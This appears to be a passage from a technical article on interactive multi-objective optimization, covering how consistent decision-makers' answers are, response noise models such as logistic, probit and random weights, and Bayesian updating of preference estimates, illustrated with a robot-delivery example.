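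The demonstration also shows how an interface can mislead users about what is achievable. According to ParetoChat's reply, the search was for a delivery time as close as possible to 30 minutes. A 30-minute solution existed, at 100,000 euros, but the user never saw it and could easily have concluded that 34 minutes was the shortest time achievable. Ceyhan explains that the user had earlier asked for balance, so the software's guess about what the user wanted affected what the user learned about the options.

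A similar problem arose with historical data from a courier service. The user twice asked for the minimum delivery delay that the system could achieve. ParetoChat responded with a weighted sum that favoured short delays, and gave delay absolute priority only when the user named the method for doing so. The user was asking what was possible, and later asked for a balanced solution. Ceyhan plans to infer people's preferences from complete session logs, and could conclude that this user cared mainly about delay unless the analysis separates questions about feasibility from statements of preference.

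Ceyhan evaluated ParetoChat with a simulated decision-maker, a language model that could look up a score for each solution but did not know the formula behind the scores. It was instructed to explore first and then concentrate on promising regions. It reviewed 5 to 7 solutions on average with ParetoChat, depending on the problem, compared with 9 to 25 with two older methods, a reference point method and NIMBUS, in which the person says which objectives should improve and which may get worse. The quality of ParetoChat's final solutions was mixed when the formula was linear, but when it was nonlinear, they were on average worse than those of both other methods on every type of problem.

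More exploration helped the simulated decision-maker find better solutions. When Ceyhan required at least 15 rounds on problems with three objectives and a linear utility function, the average number of solutions reviewed rose from 6.1 to 10.9, and the average gap to the best solution fell from 4.2% to 1.7% of the range between the best and worst on the front. Real people might benefit less, because they get tired and a striking early solution can anchor them. The hidden utility function also stayed fixed, so the experiment did not test how well the system works when a person's utility function changes.

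### How much to show before answers count

The software could show all five robots, but the three-objective problems in Ceyhan's experiment had an average of 4,928 solutions on the front. *Integration of Preferences in Decomposition Multi-Objective Optimization* (Li, Deb and Yao, 2017) argues that showing a whole front creates extra work and includes a lot of irrelevant information. It proposes finding solutions near the person's aspiration levels and some at the boundary of the front, which show the range of each objective.

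The boundary solutions are informative, but they can also act as anchors. Showing the ranges as numbers, and complete solutions only from the middle of the front, might reduce that risk. The initial aspiration levels could have the same effect. The Helsinki software started from the best value of each objective, and Korhonen and colleagues could not tell whether this biased the final choices. The program that Lotfi and colleagues tested started from the median, which is more realistic but may also be an anchor.

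If people will answer about 20 questions, as the Amsterdam traffic experts did, the software has time to show the ranges and let them make two or three requests before it records any answers as evidence. If they are likely to stop after two rounds, a separate learning phase would use up the whole session, so the software has to learn from the choices they make while exploring. It can treat those choices as weaker evidence, leave the aspiration levels out of the utility estimate, and use the last question to repeat an early comparison.

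## Measuring how consistent the answers are

A changed answer to a repeated comparison is hard to interpret without knowing how often people contradict themselves in ordinary use. Early figures from the Helsinki experiment are high. Korhonen and colleagues found that 23 of their 72 students (32%) reversed a preference at least once while choosing a washing machine and 13 (18%) did so while choosing a home, although they averaged only about two rounds.

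The students first chose among 33 machines, which differed in price, washing time and electricity use. They then chose among homes listed in Helsinki's main newspaper, which differed in price, location, area, number of rooms and condition. Everyone started from the same option. The students received extra credit, and many were looking for an apartment themselves, so they had some reason to take the task seriously. The software let them pick any efficient option it showed, regardless of their earlier choices. A method that discards options based on earlier answers would have hidden some of the reversals.

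The reversals took two forms. In an explicit cycle, a student chose the same option at least twice and later abandoned it. One student moved from machine 7 to machine 8, chose 8 again in the next round, and then went back to 7. In an implicit cycle, a student passed over an option when it first appeared and chose it later. Another student chose machine 7 when machine 32 was also on the screen, and in the next round chose 32 over 7. Of the 36 cases, 33 were implicit.

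These percentages probably understate the problem, because a student who stopped after one round had no chance to cycle. Only 45 students completed enough rounds on the homes for a later test of their choices. If those 45 include everyone who could have cycled, 29% of them did.

Only six students cycled on both problems, and Korhonen and colleagues saw no evidence of a typical "cycle-maker". About four students would have cycled on both by chance if cycling on one problem were unrelated to cycling on the other, so the numbers are too small to show whether some people are more prone to cycling. Two of the researchers suspected at first that the students had not taken the task seriously, but when these two tried the program themselves, they also made cycles.

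A student who picks a machine in round 1 is not committed to it, so a reversal could be exploration. Korhonen and colleagues doubt this because two rounds leave little room for exploring. That argument is not very strong, since looking at one alternative and coming back takes only two or three rounds. Indifference could also explain many of the implicit cycles. The program required one choice per round, so a student who liked machines 7 and 32 equally had to pick one, and could pick the other next time without changing their mind. The researchers left this possibility open, since they did not tell students about their cycles or ask whether they wanted to revise an answer.

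### Circling without random error

Korhonen and colleagues favour the explanation that people judge each option by how it differs from the one they currently hold. This follows prospect theory, in which losses count for more than equal gains. A person who judges this way can switch from option to option and end up back at the first without making any random errors.

In their example, options A, B and C have scores on two objectives, and higher is better. A gain of d counts as d on the first objective and as √d on the second. A loss counts 1.075 times as much as a gain of the same size on the same objective.

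| Move | First objective | Second objective | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (0, 1.5) to B (1.1, 0.5) | gain of 1.1: +1.1000 | loss of 1.0: −1.0750 | +0.025 |
| B (1.1, 0.5) to C (0.6, 1.0) | loss of 0.5: −0.5375 | gain of 0.5: +0.7071 | +0.170 |
| C (0.6, 1.0) to A (0, 1.5) | loss of 0.6: −0.6450 | gain of 0.5: +0.7071 | +0.062 |

Each of the three moves looks like an improvement, but together they return the person to A. The square root causes this cycle because the person gives up 1.0 on the second objective in one step, which counts as 1 before the loss-aversion multiplier, and regains it in two steps of 0.5, which together count as 1.41. Loss aversion can prevent the cycle. With a multiplier above 1.1, the move from A to B no longer looks worthwhile, so the person stays at A.

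Korhonen and colleagues also include a fourth option, D, with scores of 1.4 and 0.4. Moving from A to D looks better than moving from A to B, and once at D the person sees no reason to leave. The same person could therefore keep circling among the options or settle immediately, depending on which options the software shows.

To see whether this kind of judgment fitted real choices, the researchers gave each objective in the home problem one weight for gains and another, at least as large, for losses. The weighted gains had to exceed the weighted losses whenever a student switched homes, and the weighted losses had to exceed the weighted gains for the homes on offer whenever a student stayed. Using a linear program, which optimizes a quantity under linear constraints, the researchers found weights that met all these conditions for 39 of the 45 students. A purely linear utility function also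 fitted the choices of 19 of those 39.

That leaves 20 students whose choices made sense only if losses weighed more than gains. This is some evidence for reference dependence, but the model had ten weights for five objectives and few choices to fit. The result also explains little about the cycles, because the test compared each chosen home only with the current one and ignored the passed-over options that make up an implicit cycle. Nor can the fitted model produce a cycle like the one from A to B to C. It has no square root, so the gains on each objective equal the losses over a round trip. Since losses weigh at least as much as gains, the steps can't all be improvements.

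*Testing Prospect Theory in a Deterministic Multiple Criteria Decision-Making Environment* (1993) used two classroom experiments to compare models of how students chose between pairs of condominiums. The prospect model explained the choices better than a traditional utility function.

### Repeated pairs

The most direct measure of consistency is to show someone the same pair twice. If the person picks their favoured option with probability p each time, independently, the two answers agree with probability

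p² + (1 − p)².

This is 0.68 when p is 0.8, and 0.5 for someone who answers at random.

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session. The researchers switched the patients between left and right and reordered their features to make these pairs harder to recognise. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) used a similar design with 404 people who completed at least three sessions.

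AI developers collect large numbers of comparisons between chatbot responses and usually train on a single answer to each comparison. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a check of how consistent such answers are. For questions they had once asked ChatGPT, participants compared two responses, one of which drew on stored personal information. Ten participants came back three days later and repeated 75 comparisons.

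| Study | Pairs repeated | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boerstler and colleagues | three clear-cut | answers matching the person's usual choice | 99.0–99.6% |
| Boerstler and colleagues | three contested | answers matching the person's usual choice | 85.8–87.9% |
| Keswani and colleagues | six, from easy to hard | answers matching the person's usual choice | about 80–94% |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | first answer "much better" | same response preferred twice | 73.9% (34 of 46) |
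| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | first answer "slightly better" | same response preferred twice | 58.6% (17 of 29) |

Answers look much steadier in the kidney studies than in the chatbot study, but part of the difference comes from how consistency was measured. Someone who makes their usual choice 86% of the time gives the same answer on two occasions only about 76% of the time. The chatbot figures come from just ten people, and the 15-point gap between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. The kidney figures come from unusually committed participants, because Keswani and colleagues started with 1,410 people and kept only those who passed every attention check and returned at least twice.

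Answers vary most when the options are close. Boerstler and colleagues estimated a utility function for each person and found that, on contested pairs, answers were less stable when the two patients' estimated utilities were closer together. They found no sign that haste caused the instability, since answers that departed from a person's usual choice took longer, a median of 8 seconds rather than 6. Inattention may still matter in other settings. Jenke and King (2026) report in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability* that preoccupation predicts unstable answers to survey questions.

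A consistency rate therefore depends on both the person and the pairs they are asked about. For the robot decision-maker with a weight of 0.6 on speed, P2 leads P5 by 0.21 in utility but leads P3 by only 0.04. This person will look much more consistent if the software repeats only P2 against P5 than if it repeats only P2 against P3. As a search narrows, the options it offers get closer in utility, so consistency should fall late in a session even if the person hasn't changed.

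Offering "about the same" as an answer helps separate indifference from reversal. Participants in the chatbot study gave that answer in 148 of the 821 judgments that passed quality checks. Without that option, many of those judgments would probably have been close to random.

A few repeated pairs give little information about one person's consistency. With three repeated pairs, someone with an 80% chance of repeating each answer has about a 50% chance of repeating all three, and someone with a 60% chance of repeating each answer has about a 20% chance. Large labelling projects can include more repeats. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026) repeats 20 of its 1,800 scenarios about robot behaviour and gives more weight to participants whose selections stay the same. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) calculates that comparing annotators with themselves can reveal more about their diligence than comparing them with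 an expert, especially when the options are nearly equal in quality.

Using repeated questions to grade people has risks, however. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will give consistent answers to a question the researcher did not mean to ask. When they removed highly inconsistent raters from existing data about AI responses, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Removing these raters therefore changed whose views counted, rather than just removing random noise that averages out.

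### Swapped positions

Someone who always clicks the option on the left will pass every repeat test that keeps the layout the same. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and none of them mentioned position as a reason.

Swapping the sides on the second showing reveals a position effect. Suppose the left-hand robot always seems better by 0.05. The person above then picks P2 when P2 is on the left and P3 when P3 is. But a slip can also change the answer, so a single swapped repeat cannot show which of the two occurred. The software needs some repeats with the sides swapped and some without. If answers change more often when the sides are swapped, position is affecting them. In methods that compare each new solution with a current one, swapping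 which solution is current tests for a bias toward the status quo in the same way.

Another check is to present two identical options. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) tested attention by asking people to rate the similarity of identical responses, and 31 of 32 ratings were the maximum. In a preference task, identical options can reveal a tendency to pick one side, but measuring that tendency takes many such questions.

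Asking people to confirm their answers is a much weaker check. Wu had 50 people compare AI responses and then, on 200 occasions, presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants missed 91% of these swaps, and many justified a choice they had not made. Boerstler and colleagues asked people to confirm each decision, and participants went back in fewer than 2% of trials. This may mean that they made few slips, or that they didn't notice the ones they made.

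### Dominated options

To check attention, the software can offer P2 against an invented robot with a speed of 0.70 and an energy saving of 0.45. P2 is better by 0.05 on both objectives, so anyone who wants more of both should choose it, whatever their weights. The check therefore uses up a question without giving any information about those weights. A small gap will also catch people who make ordinary errors, so a check meant to catch only those who are not reading at all needs a large gap.

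Health researchers use this check in discrete choice experiments, which are surveys that ask people to choose among described treatments or services. *Assessing Rationality in Discrete Choice* (Tervonen, 2018) reviewed 112 of these experiments and found dominance tests in 28. Between 0% and 21% of participants chose the dominated option, depending on the study, and 46% of the studies with a test excluded people based on the result. But more people chose the dominated option than expected in only 2 of the 15 choice sets that Tervonen analysed.

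Respondents can also have a good reason for choosing a dominated option. Genie, Reed and Ozdemir (2026), in *Guidance or Misdirection?*, offered 626 heart failure patients a choice between two devices that carried risks without benefits and no device at all. A device was chosen by 340 patients, half of whom then received a message explaining that it would not help and could harm them. According to Healthcare Economist's *Respondent selection of dominated choices in discrete choice experiments* (2026), 71% of those who received the message still wanted a device. They may have believed that a medical device must have some benefit that the description left out. In that case, the option was dominated on the listed objectives but not on the ones the patients cared about, and excluding these patients would remove people with strong and stable preferences. MacDonald, Gonzalez Sepulveda and colleagues,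 in *Strong Preferences or Simplifying Heuristics*, recommend treating such failures as unexpected responses that need further inquiry.

### Transitivity triples

In a transitivity test, a person compares three options in pairs, and the answers are checked for a circle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Two of the eight possible sets of answers are circular, so someone who clicks at random passes 75% of the time. If a person has a firm ranking but makes an error on each comparison with probability e, the chance of a circle is e(1 − e). This is half the chance of getting mismatched answers by repeating a pair. With an error rate of 10%, the chance is 9% for a circle and 18% for a mismatch. Repeating a pair therefore detects random error better and takes fewer questions.

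Testing triples can detect systematic cycles that repeated questions miss. The person who circled from A to B to C prefers B to A, C to B and A to C, whichever option is current, so their answers to every repeated pair would match, even with the current option swapped. Data on tests of triples are scarce. Johnson, Yang and Reed (2019), in *The Internal Validity of Discrete Choice Experiment Data*, collected test results for 55 data sets and found that repeated questions had the highest rate of failure. Only three included a transitivity test, and none of those three showed a failure.

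Some interactive formats make circular answers impossible. In the pairwise task given to Amsterdam traffic experts, a setting that lost a comparison never came back, so any series of answers fits some ranking, however erratic the expert. To test transitivity, the software has to bring back a setting that lost earlier and compare it with the latest winner.

### Measures that need no extra questions

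Software can also measure consistency from answers to ordinary questions by calculating the root likelihood, which is the geometric mean of the probabilities that a fitted model gave to the answers a person chose. If those probabilities were 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2, the root likelihood would be 0.56, barely above the 0.5 that pure guessing would score with two options per question. *The Sensitivity and Specificity of Repeated and Dominant Choice Tasks* (Jonker, Roudijk and Maas) compared this measure with repeated and dominated questions as ways to identify people who had answered badly in four surveys. The root likelihood did considerably better in all but one scenario.

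They used a model that drew on many respondents' answers, which are usually not available in an interactive session with one decision-maker. A model fitted only to that person's 20 answers will tend to make them look more consistent than they are. The score drops if the utility function has the wrong form. The decision-maker who needed robots to meet a delivery window would look careless under a linear model, even after answering every question correctly.

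Reports often use "reliability" for agreement between groups as well as for the consistency of each person's answers. *LLMAdBench* (2026) split people's judgments about advertising in chatbot responses into random halves and found a reliability of about 0.97 between them. This shows that the average is stable, but not that each person answers consistently. If 70% of answers favour one placement, the halves will agree whether 70% of people always pick it or everyone picks it 70% of the time.

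A decision-maker may tolerate only three checks in a session of about 20 questions. A reasonable choice would be to repeat one clear pair and one close pair, each after a gap and with the sides swapped, and to compare one earlier loser with the current winner. A changed answer on the clear pair would be the most worrying, because the two options are not close enough to explain it.

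## Choosing a model of response noise

A changed answer is more worrying if the decision-maker was unlikely to give it by chance. A response noise model is a formula for that likelihood: the probability of each answer, given a utility function. The software needs one to decide how far a surprising answer should move its estimate.

The simplest model has a constant error rate, e. The decision-maker picks the option with the higher utility with probability 1 − e, whatever the options are. If e is 10%, someone with a weight of 0.6 on speed picks P2 over P3 90% of the time and P2 over P5 just as often, although P2's utility is only 0.04 higher than P3's and 0.21 higher than P5's. The kidney studies are evidence against this model, because people's answers varied far more on contested pairs than on clear-cut ones. *Testing Different Stochastic Specifications of Risky Choice* (Loomes and Sugden,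 1998) also found that a constant error rate generally performed poorly when people answered each question about gambles twice. True-and-error models, which estimate error rates from repeated answers, can give each pair its own rate.

### Errors that become rarer as the gap grows

In the logistic model, also called the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of choosing A over B depends on the difference in utility:

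P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(u(A) − u(B)))).

The number β measures how sharply choices respond to that difference. At β = 0 the person guesses at random, and as β grows their answers approach perfect accuracy. With β at 20, P2's lead of 0.04 over P3 means the person picks P2 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−20 × 0.04)), or 69%. P2 leads P5 by 0.21, so they pick P2 over P5 98.5% of the time. They would make the surprising choice of P4 over P3 about 14% of the time, because P3 leads P4 by only 0.09.

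The formula comes from adding a random error to each option's utility before the comparison, as Zintgraf and colleagues did. Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, attribute such errors to limited attention, mood and imperfect perception of the question. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution (a slightly lopsided bell curve) with scale σ, the result is the logistic model with β = 1/σ.

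Normally distributed errors lead to the probit model, which goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. *Learning Modulo Theories for preference elicitation in hybrid domains* (2015) gives the derivation. Two independent errors with standard deviation σ differ by an amount with standard deviation √2σ, so

P(A over B) = Φ((u(A) − u(B)) / (√2σ)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ at 0.06, the person picks P2 over P3 68% of the time and P2 over P5 99.3% of the time, almost the same as before. *Improving pairwise comparison models using Empirical Bayes shrinkage* (2018) likewise sees very little practical difference between the two models. They differ mainly on rare errors. A choice of P5 over P2 has a probability of 1.5% in the logistic model and 0.7% in the probit model, so software using the probit model would react more strongly to it.

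The choice between them matters more when the person picks from several solutions at once. The logistic formula then gives each option a probability proportional to exp(βu). P3 has a 31% chance against P2 alone, but adding an exact copy of P2 to the screen lowers that to 18%, although the person faces the same decision. This happens because the ratio between two options' probabilities never depends on what else is available, a property that *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) describes as a particular concern. A probit model can avoid this by letting the errors on similar options rise and fall together.

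### β depends on the scale of utility

Multiplying every utility by 10 and dividing β by 10 leaves every probability unchanged. The analyst therefore cannot estimate both β and the scale of utility from the answers, and has to fix one of them. The robot example fixes the scale by scoring each objective from 0 to 1 and making the weights add up to 1. Chen and Liu do the same for money gambles by setting the utility of the worst outcome to 0 and the best to 1, and then estimate the utility function and the noise together.

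Even with the scale fixed, one pair is not enough to determine both β and w. P2's lead over P3 is 0.4w − 0.2, so a choice rate of 69% shows only that β(0.4w − 0.2) is 0.8. Both a β of 20 with a weight of 0.6 and a β of 8 with a weight of 0.75 fit. Adding a different pair can determine both values. If the person also picks P2 over P1 65% of the time, then β(0.3 − 0.45w) is about 0.6, and only β = 20 and w = 0.6 satisfy both equations.

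A change of units can therefore make the model badly misjudge the noise in the decision-maker's answers. If the software starts scoring objectives from 0 to 100 and keeps β at 20, it will treat the decision-maker as practically infallible. *Bayesian Optimization with Preference Exploration using a Monotonic Neural Network Ensemble* (2025) calls this sensitivity to scale a fundamental limitation of the standard Bradley-Terry model. The problem can also arise during a search if the optimizer rescales its objectives whenever it finds a new best score, because rescaling changes how much noise a given β implies.

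### Varying weights, lapses and ties

In a random utility weights model, the person judges each pair without error but uses a different weight each time. Suppose they draw a new weight on speed for each answer, uniformly between 0.35 and 0.85. They pick P2 over P3 whenever the weight is above 0.5, which happens 70% of the time.

This looks much like the logistic model on P2 and P3, but not on other pairs. The table includes the dominated robot (speed 0.70, energy saving 0.45) used earlier as an attention check.

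| Better option, then worse | Gap at w = 0.6 | Constant 10% error | Logistic, β = 20 | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P2, P3 | 0.04 | 90% | 69% | 70% |
| P2, dominated robot | 0.05 | 90% | 73% | 100% |
| P3, P4 | 0.09 | 90% | 86% | 95% |
| P2, P5 | 0.21 | 90% | 98.5% | 88% |

With random weights, the person never picks the dominated robot, because P2 is better at every weight. They also make more errors on P2 against P5 than on P3 against P4, although the gap between the first two is more than twice as large. The error rate depends on how often the weight crosses the switching point, which is 0.41 for P2 and P5 and 0.375 for P3 and P4.

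Any of these models can include a lapse rate, λ, for answers that have nothing to do with the options, such as a slip of the mouse. With probability λ the person picks at random, so the chance of choosing A becomes

λ/2 + (1 − λ) × P(A over B).

A lapse rate of 4% barely changes the predictions for close pairs, but it gives even the worst option at least a 2% chance of being chosen. Without it, a logistic model with β = 20 assigns a probability of about 1 in 3,000 to an error on a gap of 0.4, so one careless click could outweigh many careful answers.

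Some systems also accept a tie. Li, Lai and Yao (2022), in *Interactive Evolutionary Multi-Objective Optimization via Learning-to-Rank*, describe queries in which the person can call one solution better than, worse than or indifferent to another. To model this, the analyst can add a threshold τ and assume that the person reports a tie whenever the gap, including the error, is smaller than τ. In logistic form,

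P(A better) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(u(A) − u(B) − τ))),

with the same formula for B after swapping the two options, and the remaining probability goes to a tie. If τ is 0.03, the person prefers P2 to P3 55% of the time, prefers P3 20% of the time and reports a tie 25% of the time. Ties fall to 2% for P2 against P5. A tie is therefore informative, because it suggests that the gap is small.

### Evidence from repeated choices

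Most of the evidence on the shape of errors comes from choices between money gambles. In *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025) had 103 students choose between 37 pairs of gambles, each shown four times with other questions in between. They estimated each student's utility function from 20 other pairs, so they measured utility gaps and errors from different choices. Students gave the same answer all four times in 81% of cases, and the inconsistent answers were concentrated where the two gambles had similar utilities.

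People could also vary their answers on purpose, for instance to spread their risk. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues tested this by letting the students choose a mixture of the two gambles directly, and the mixtures did not match the proportions in their repeated choices. In another experiment, 221 people gave inconsistent answers in 32% of cases, but when they could pay for a coin flip to decide for them, they did so only 4.5% of the time. A few said they were hedging, and they had a reason to, because the researchers paid out one randomly selected choice. Someone choosing a single robot has less to gain from mixing.

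The error rate thus falls as the utility gap grows, which favours the logistic and probit models over a constant error rate. Stott (2006) fitted 256 combinations of value, probability-weighting and choice functions to choices between gambles, and the best one used a logistic choice function. However, the components interacted, so the logistic function may not be best with every utility function.

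The logistic model is worse at explaining choices that involve dominated options. In the table, it gives the dominated robot a 27% chance of being chosen, so a person shown that pair four times would have about a 71% chance of contradicting themselves. Only 4 of the 103 students contradicted themselves on a pair where one gamble dominated the other, even though the two expected utilities were very close. Loomes and Sugden also observed fewer violations of dominance than a model with added noise predicts. Random preferences could not explain the few violations that did occur, which is a good reason to combine random preferences with a lapse rate.

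People avoid dominated options only if they notice the dominance. In *Testing Descriptive Utility Theories* (Birnbaum and Navarrete, 1998), most people preferred a gamble with a 92% chance of $99, a 3% chance of $91 and a 5% chance of $6 to one with a 95% chance of $99, a 3% chance of $8 and a 2% chance of $6, even though the second gamble dominates the first. Someone comparing traffic settings on eleven objectives could likewise miss dominance that would be easy to see in a table with two.

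Noise also seems to depend on the pair of options being compared instead of on each option separately. In *Testing the 'standard' model of stochastic choice under risk*, Butler, Isoni and Loomes (2012) had 138 people compare two kinds of bet with the same alternatives. One bet offered a high probability of £10 and the other a 25% chance of £40. As the researchers raised a sure payment from £4 to £10, people abandoned the £40 bet more gradually than the £10 bet, as if the £40 bet were harder to judge. When the alternative was a growing chance of £60, they abandoned the £10 bet more gradually. About 73% of participants showed this reversal. It should not happen if each bet has its own independent error, but Butler and colleagues could reproduce it by redrawing a person's attitude to risk for each choice.

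For choices with several objectives, *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) proposes that the ease of a comparison depends on the utility gap divided by how dissimilar the options are. One measure of dissimilarity is the sum of the absolute weighted differences on each objective. With this measure, the ratio is 0.04/0.20 = 0.20 for P2 and P3, 0.43 for P3 and P4, 0.37 for P2 and P5, and 1 for P2 and the dominated robot. Replacing β times the gap with four times this ratio in the logistic formula gives choice rates of 69%, 85%, 81% and 98%. This model is as convenient as the logistic model and makes dominated choices rare, so it seems a sensible default when combined with a small lapse rate.

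How noise depends on the distance between options also affects which questions the software asks. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) notes that a constant noise parameter favours queries about options that are far apart. One alternative divides the parameter by the distance, and another makes it decrease exponentially with distance. The paper suggests that people are most confident at some intermediate distance, because very similar options are hard to separate and very different ones have little in common. If so, a constant parameter would lead the software to ask questions that people answer unreliably.

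### People, practice and what the screen shows

Some people are much more consistent than others. Half of the 103 students were inconsistent on at least six of the 37 pairs, while three were consistent on all of them. This does not prove that the students differed in β, because some may have been closer to indifference on more pairs. However, *Decisions, Error and Heterogeneity* (Ballinger and Wilcox, 1997) tested several common assumptions about how choice probabilities vary between people, and none held. A β estimated from other people is therefore best treated as a first guess.

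Practice also changes the noise. Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn (2024), in *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value*, analysed the choices of 155 people who answered the same questions about gambles in four blocks. Two answers to the same question matched 80.7% of the time on average, and matches became more common in later blocks. But the choices did not get closer to maximizing expected value or expected utility. People seemed to rely more on simple rules, so β can rise without people having a clearer idea of what they want.

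Fatigue could lower β again, and software that keeps β constant may mistake the change for a new preference. *Alleviating the Constant Stochastic Variance Assumption in Decision Research* warns that assuming constant noise can lead to unjustified conclusions when noise differs between conditions. Suppose the decision-maker picks P2 over P3 69% of the time early on and 60% later. Their weight may have fallen from 0.6 to 0.55, or β may have fallen from 20 to 10. Choices between P2 and P1 distinguish the two explanations. The decision-maker would go from picking P2 over P1 65% of the time to 74% if the weight had changed, but to 57% if β had fallen.

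Policies add another source of noise if the decision-maker watches individual runs instead of reading average scores. In the airport example, the road is faster than the subway unless there is an accident, so a traveller who watches one trip by each route will prefer the road 90% of the time and the subway 10%. That looks like a constant 10% error, although the traveller judged every trip correctly. Chen and Liu's model for gambles avoids this confusion by calculating the expected utility over all outcomes and then adding the response error. It could also apply to policies, but only if the screen shows how the outcomes vary.

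### Response times

People also take longer to choose when the options are close, so the time they take can show how strong a preference is. In a drift-diffusion model, noisy evidence builds up until it reaches a limit in favour of one option. Suppose the evidence drifts towards the better option at a rate of k times the utility gap d, the limits are a distance a from the start on either side, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 per unit of time. Choices then follow the logistic model with β = 2ak, and the average decision time is

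(a / (k × d)) × tanh(a × k × d).

If β is 20, choosing between P2 and P3 takes about twice as long on average as choosing between P2 and P5. If two people both pick P2 over P3, the one who decides faster probably has the stronger preference. The formula also explains why hurried answers are less reliable, since stopping at a lower limit reduces β.

*Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning* (2025) adds such measurements to a model of choices with several criteria. But response times also include the time people take to read the screen and click, and Alós-Ferrer and colleagues point out that people usually speed up as they get used to a task. A very fast answer may also come from someone who did not read the options. The software should therefore compare each response time with the same person's recent times on similar screens, and give it less weight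 than the choice itself.

### Are the answers independent?

To combine several answers, most methods multiply their probabilities:

P(all answers | u) = P(answer 1 | u) × P(answer 2 | u) × …

This assumes that the answers are independent given the utility function, so once the utilities and the options are known, earlier answers do not help to predict the next one. The software can still use earlier answers to choose its questions without violating this assumption.

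Wilcox (2024), in *Conditional Independence in a Binary Choice Experiment*, tested the independence assumption directly. He gave 204 people two sets of 50 choices between gambles, with 12 pairs appearing in both. He designed the question just before each repeated pair to attract a risky choice in one set and a safe choice in the other. If people tended to repeat or alternate their choices, their answers to the repeated pairs would differ between the sets. The average effect was 0.007, with a standard error of 0.008, so Wilcox found no sign of dependence.

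This is reassuring for carefully designed experiments, but the test covered only the immediately preceding choice. An average near zero could also occur if some people tend to repeat their choices and others tend to alternate. Spicer and colleagues likewise found that repeating the questions in the same order did not make answers more consistent, but answers matched less often when the repetitions were further apart. People may have remembered their recent answers, or their preferences may have shifted slowly, and either would violate the assumption.

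Errors can spread more easily in interactive sessions. In the Amsterdam traffic study, the winning setting stayed on the screen for the next comparison. An expert who misread its scores and did not check them again could have carried the same mistake into several answers. Multiplying the probabilities of those answers would then count one mistake as several separate pieces of evidence.

### What a wrong β does

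Suppose the decision-maker compares P2 and P3 ten times and picks P2 seven times. The weight that best fits these answers depends heavily on the β the software assumes.

| Assumed β | Estimated lead of P2 over P3 | Estimated weight on speed | Recommended robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.085 | 0.71 | P1 |
| 20 | 0.042 | 0.61 | P2 |
| 40 | 0.021 | 0.55 | P2 |

If β is too low, the software assumes that errors are common, so it infers a strong preference from seven choices out of ten. Here, that exaggerates the weight on speed enough to change the recommendation. If β is too high, the software assumes that errors are rare, so it attributes the three choices of P3 to near-indifference and moves the estimate towards 0.5.

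A high β also makes the software overreact to a single slip. With β at 80, a person with a weight of 0.6 would pick P4 over P3 only about once in 1,300 times, instead of once in seven. If that person picked P4 after misreading a column, the software would change its estimate of the weight considerably. Many elicitation methods rule out every weight that conflicts with an answer, which amounts to an infinite β. *Bayesian preference elicitation for multiobjective combinatorial optimization* (Bourdache, Perny and Spanjaard, 2020) points out that such methods give people no chance to revise their opinions and can be sensitive to errors. The paper instead adds normally distributed noise to the utility difference, so an unexpected answer makes some weights less likely without eliminating them.

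Twenty answers are rarely enough to estimate β accurately for one person. A reasonable approach is to start with a value from other people who answered similar questions, adjust it using the person's answers to repeated tradeoffs, and check whether halving or doubling it changes the recommended solution. Questions with a dominated option are a poor basis for this estimate, because most people reject that option even when it is only slightly worse. Including these questions would make the decision-maker look far more reliable than they are on real tradeoffs.

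## Updating the preference estimate from noisy answers

The simplest update treats every answer as correct and rules out all the weights that disagree with it. With more than two objectives, each answer cuts the space of weights along a plane and leaves a polyhedron (a solid with flat faces), so researchers call these methods polyhedral. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) states the assumption behind them, that the decision-maker has one true utility function and that answers are given and recorded without error. Such methods are still common. Quadt and colleagues excluded three algorithms from their comparison, one of them from 2026, because these cannot handle inconsistent answers and only work if they assume the right kind of utility function.

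If the answers are accurate, the method is quick. Halving the range of w with each answer narrows it to less than 0.01 after seven questions. But a single slip can remove the true weight for good. Suppose the decision-maker has a weight of 0.6 and the software first offers P2 and P3. With β at 20, there is a 31% chance that they pick P3, which rules out every weight above 0.5. The software then offers P3 and P4, and the decision-maker correctly picks P3. That leaves weights between 0.375 and 0.5, and P3 is the best robot for all of them, so the session ends with the wrong robot and no contradiction.

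This slip does little harm because P3 is only 0.04 worse than P2. Slips on close pairs usually do limited damage, since the remaining weights include some near the true one. A careless click on a pair that is far apart can do much more. Errors are also hard to avoid entirely. If 16% of answers are wrong, the chance of answering 15 questions without an error is about 7%.

### The Bayesian update

Bayes' rule keeps every weight and changes its probability instead:

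P(w | answer) ∝ P(w) × P(answer | w).

The last factor comes from the response noise model. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and the software rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the weight on speed must be 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, and all three are equally likely at first. The decision-maker picks P1 over P2 and then P3 over P2. With the logistic model and β at 20, the calculation goes as follows:

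| | w = 0.4 | w = 0.6 | w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best robot | P3 | P2 | P1 |
| Probability before the answers | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Probability of picking P1 over P2 | 0.083 | 0.354 | 0.769 |
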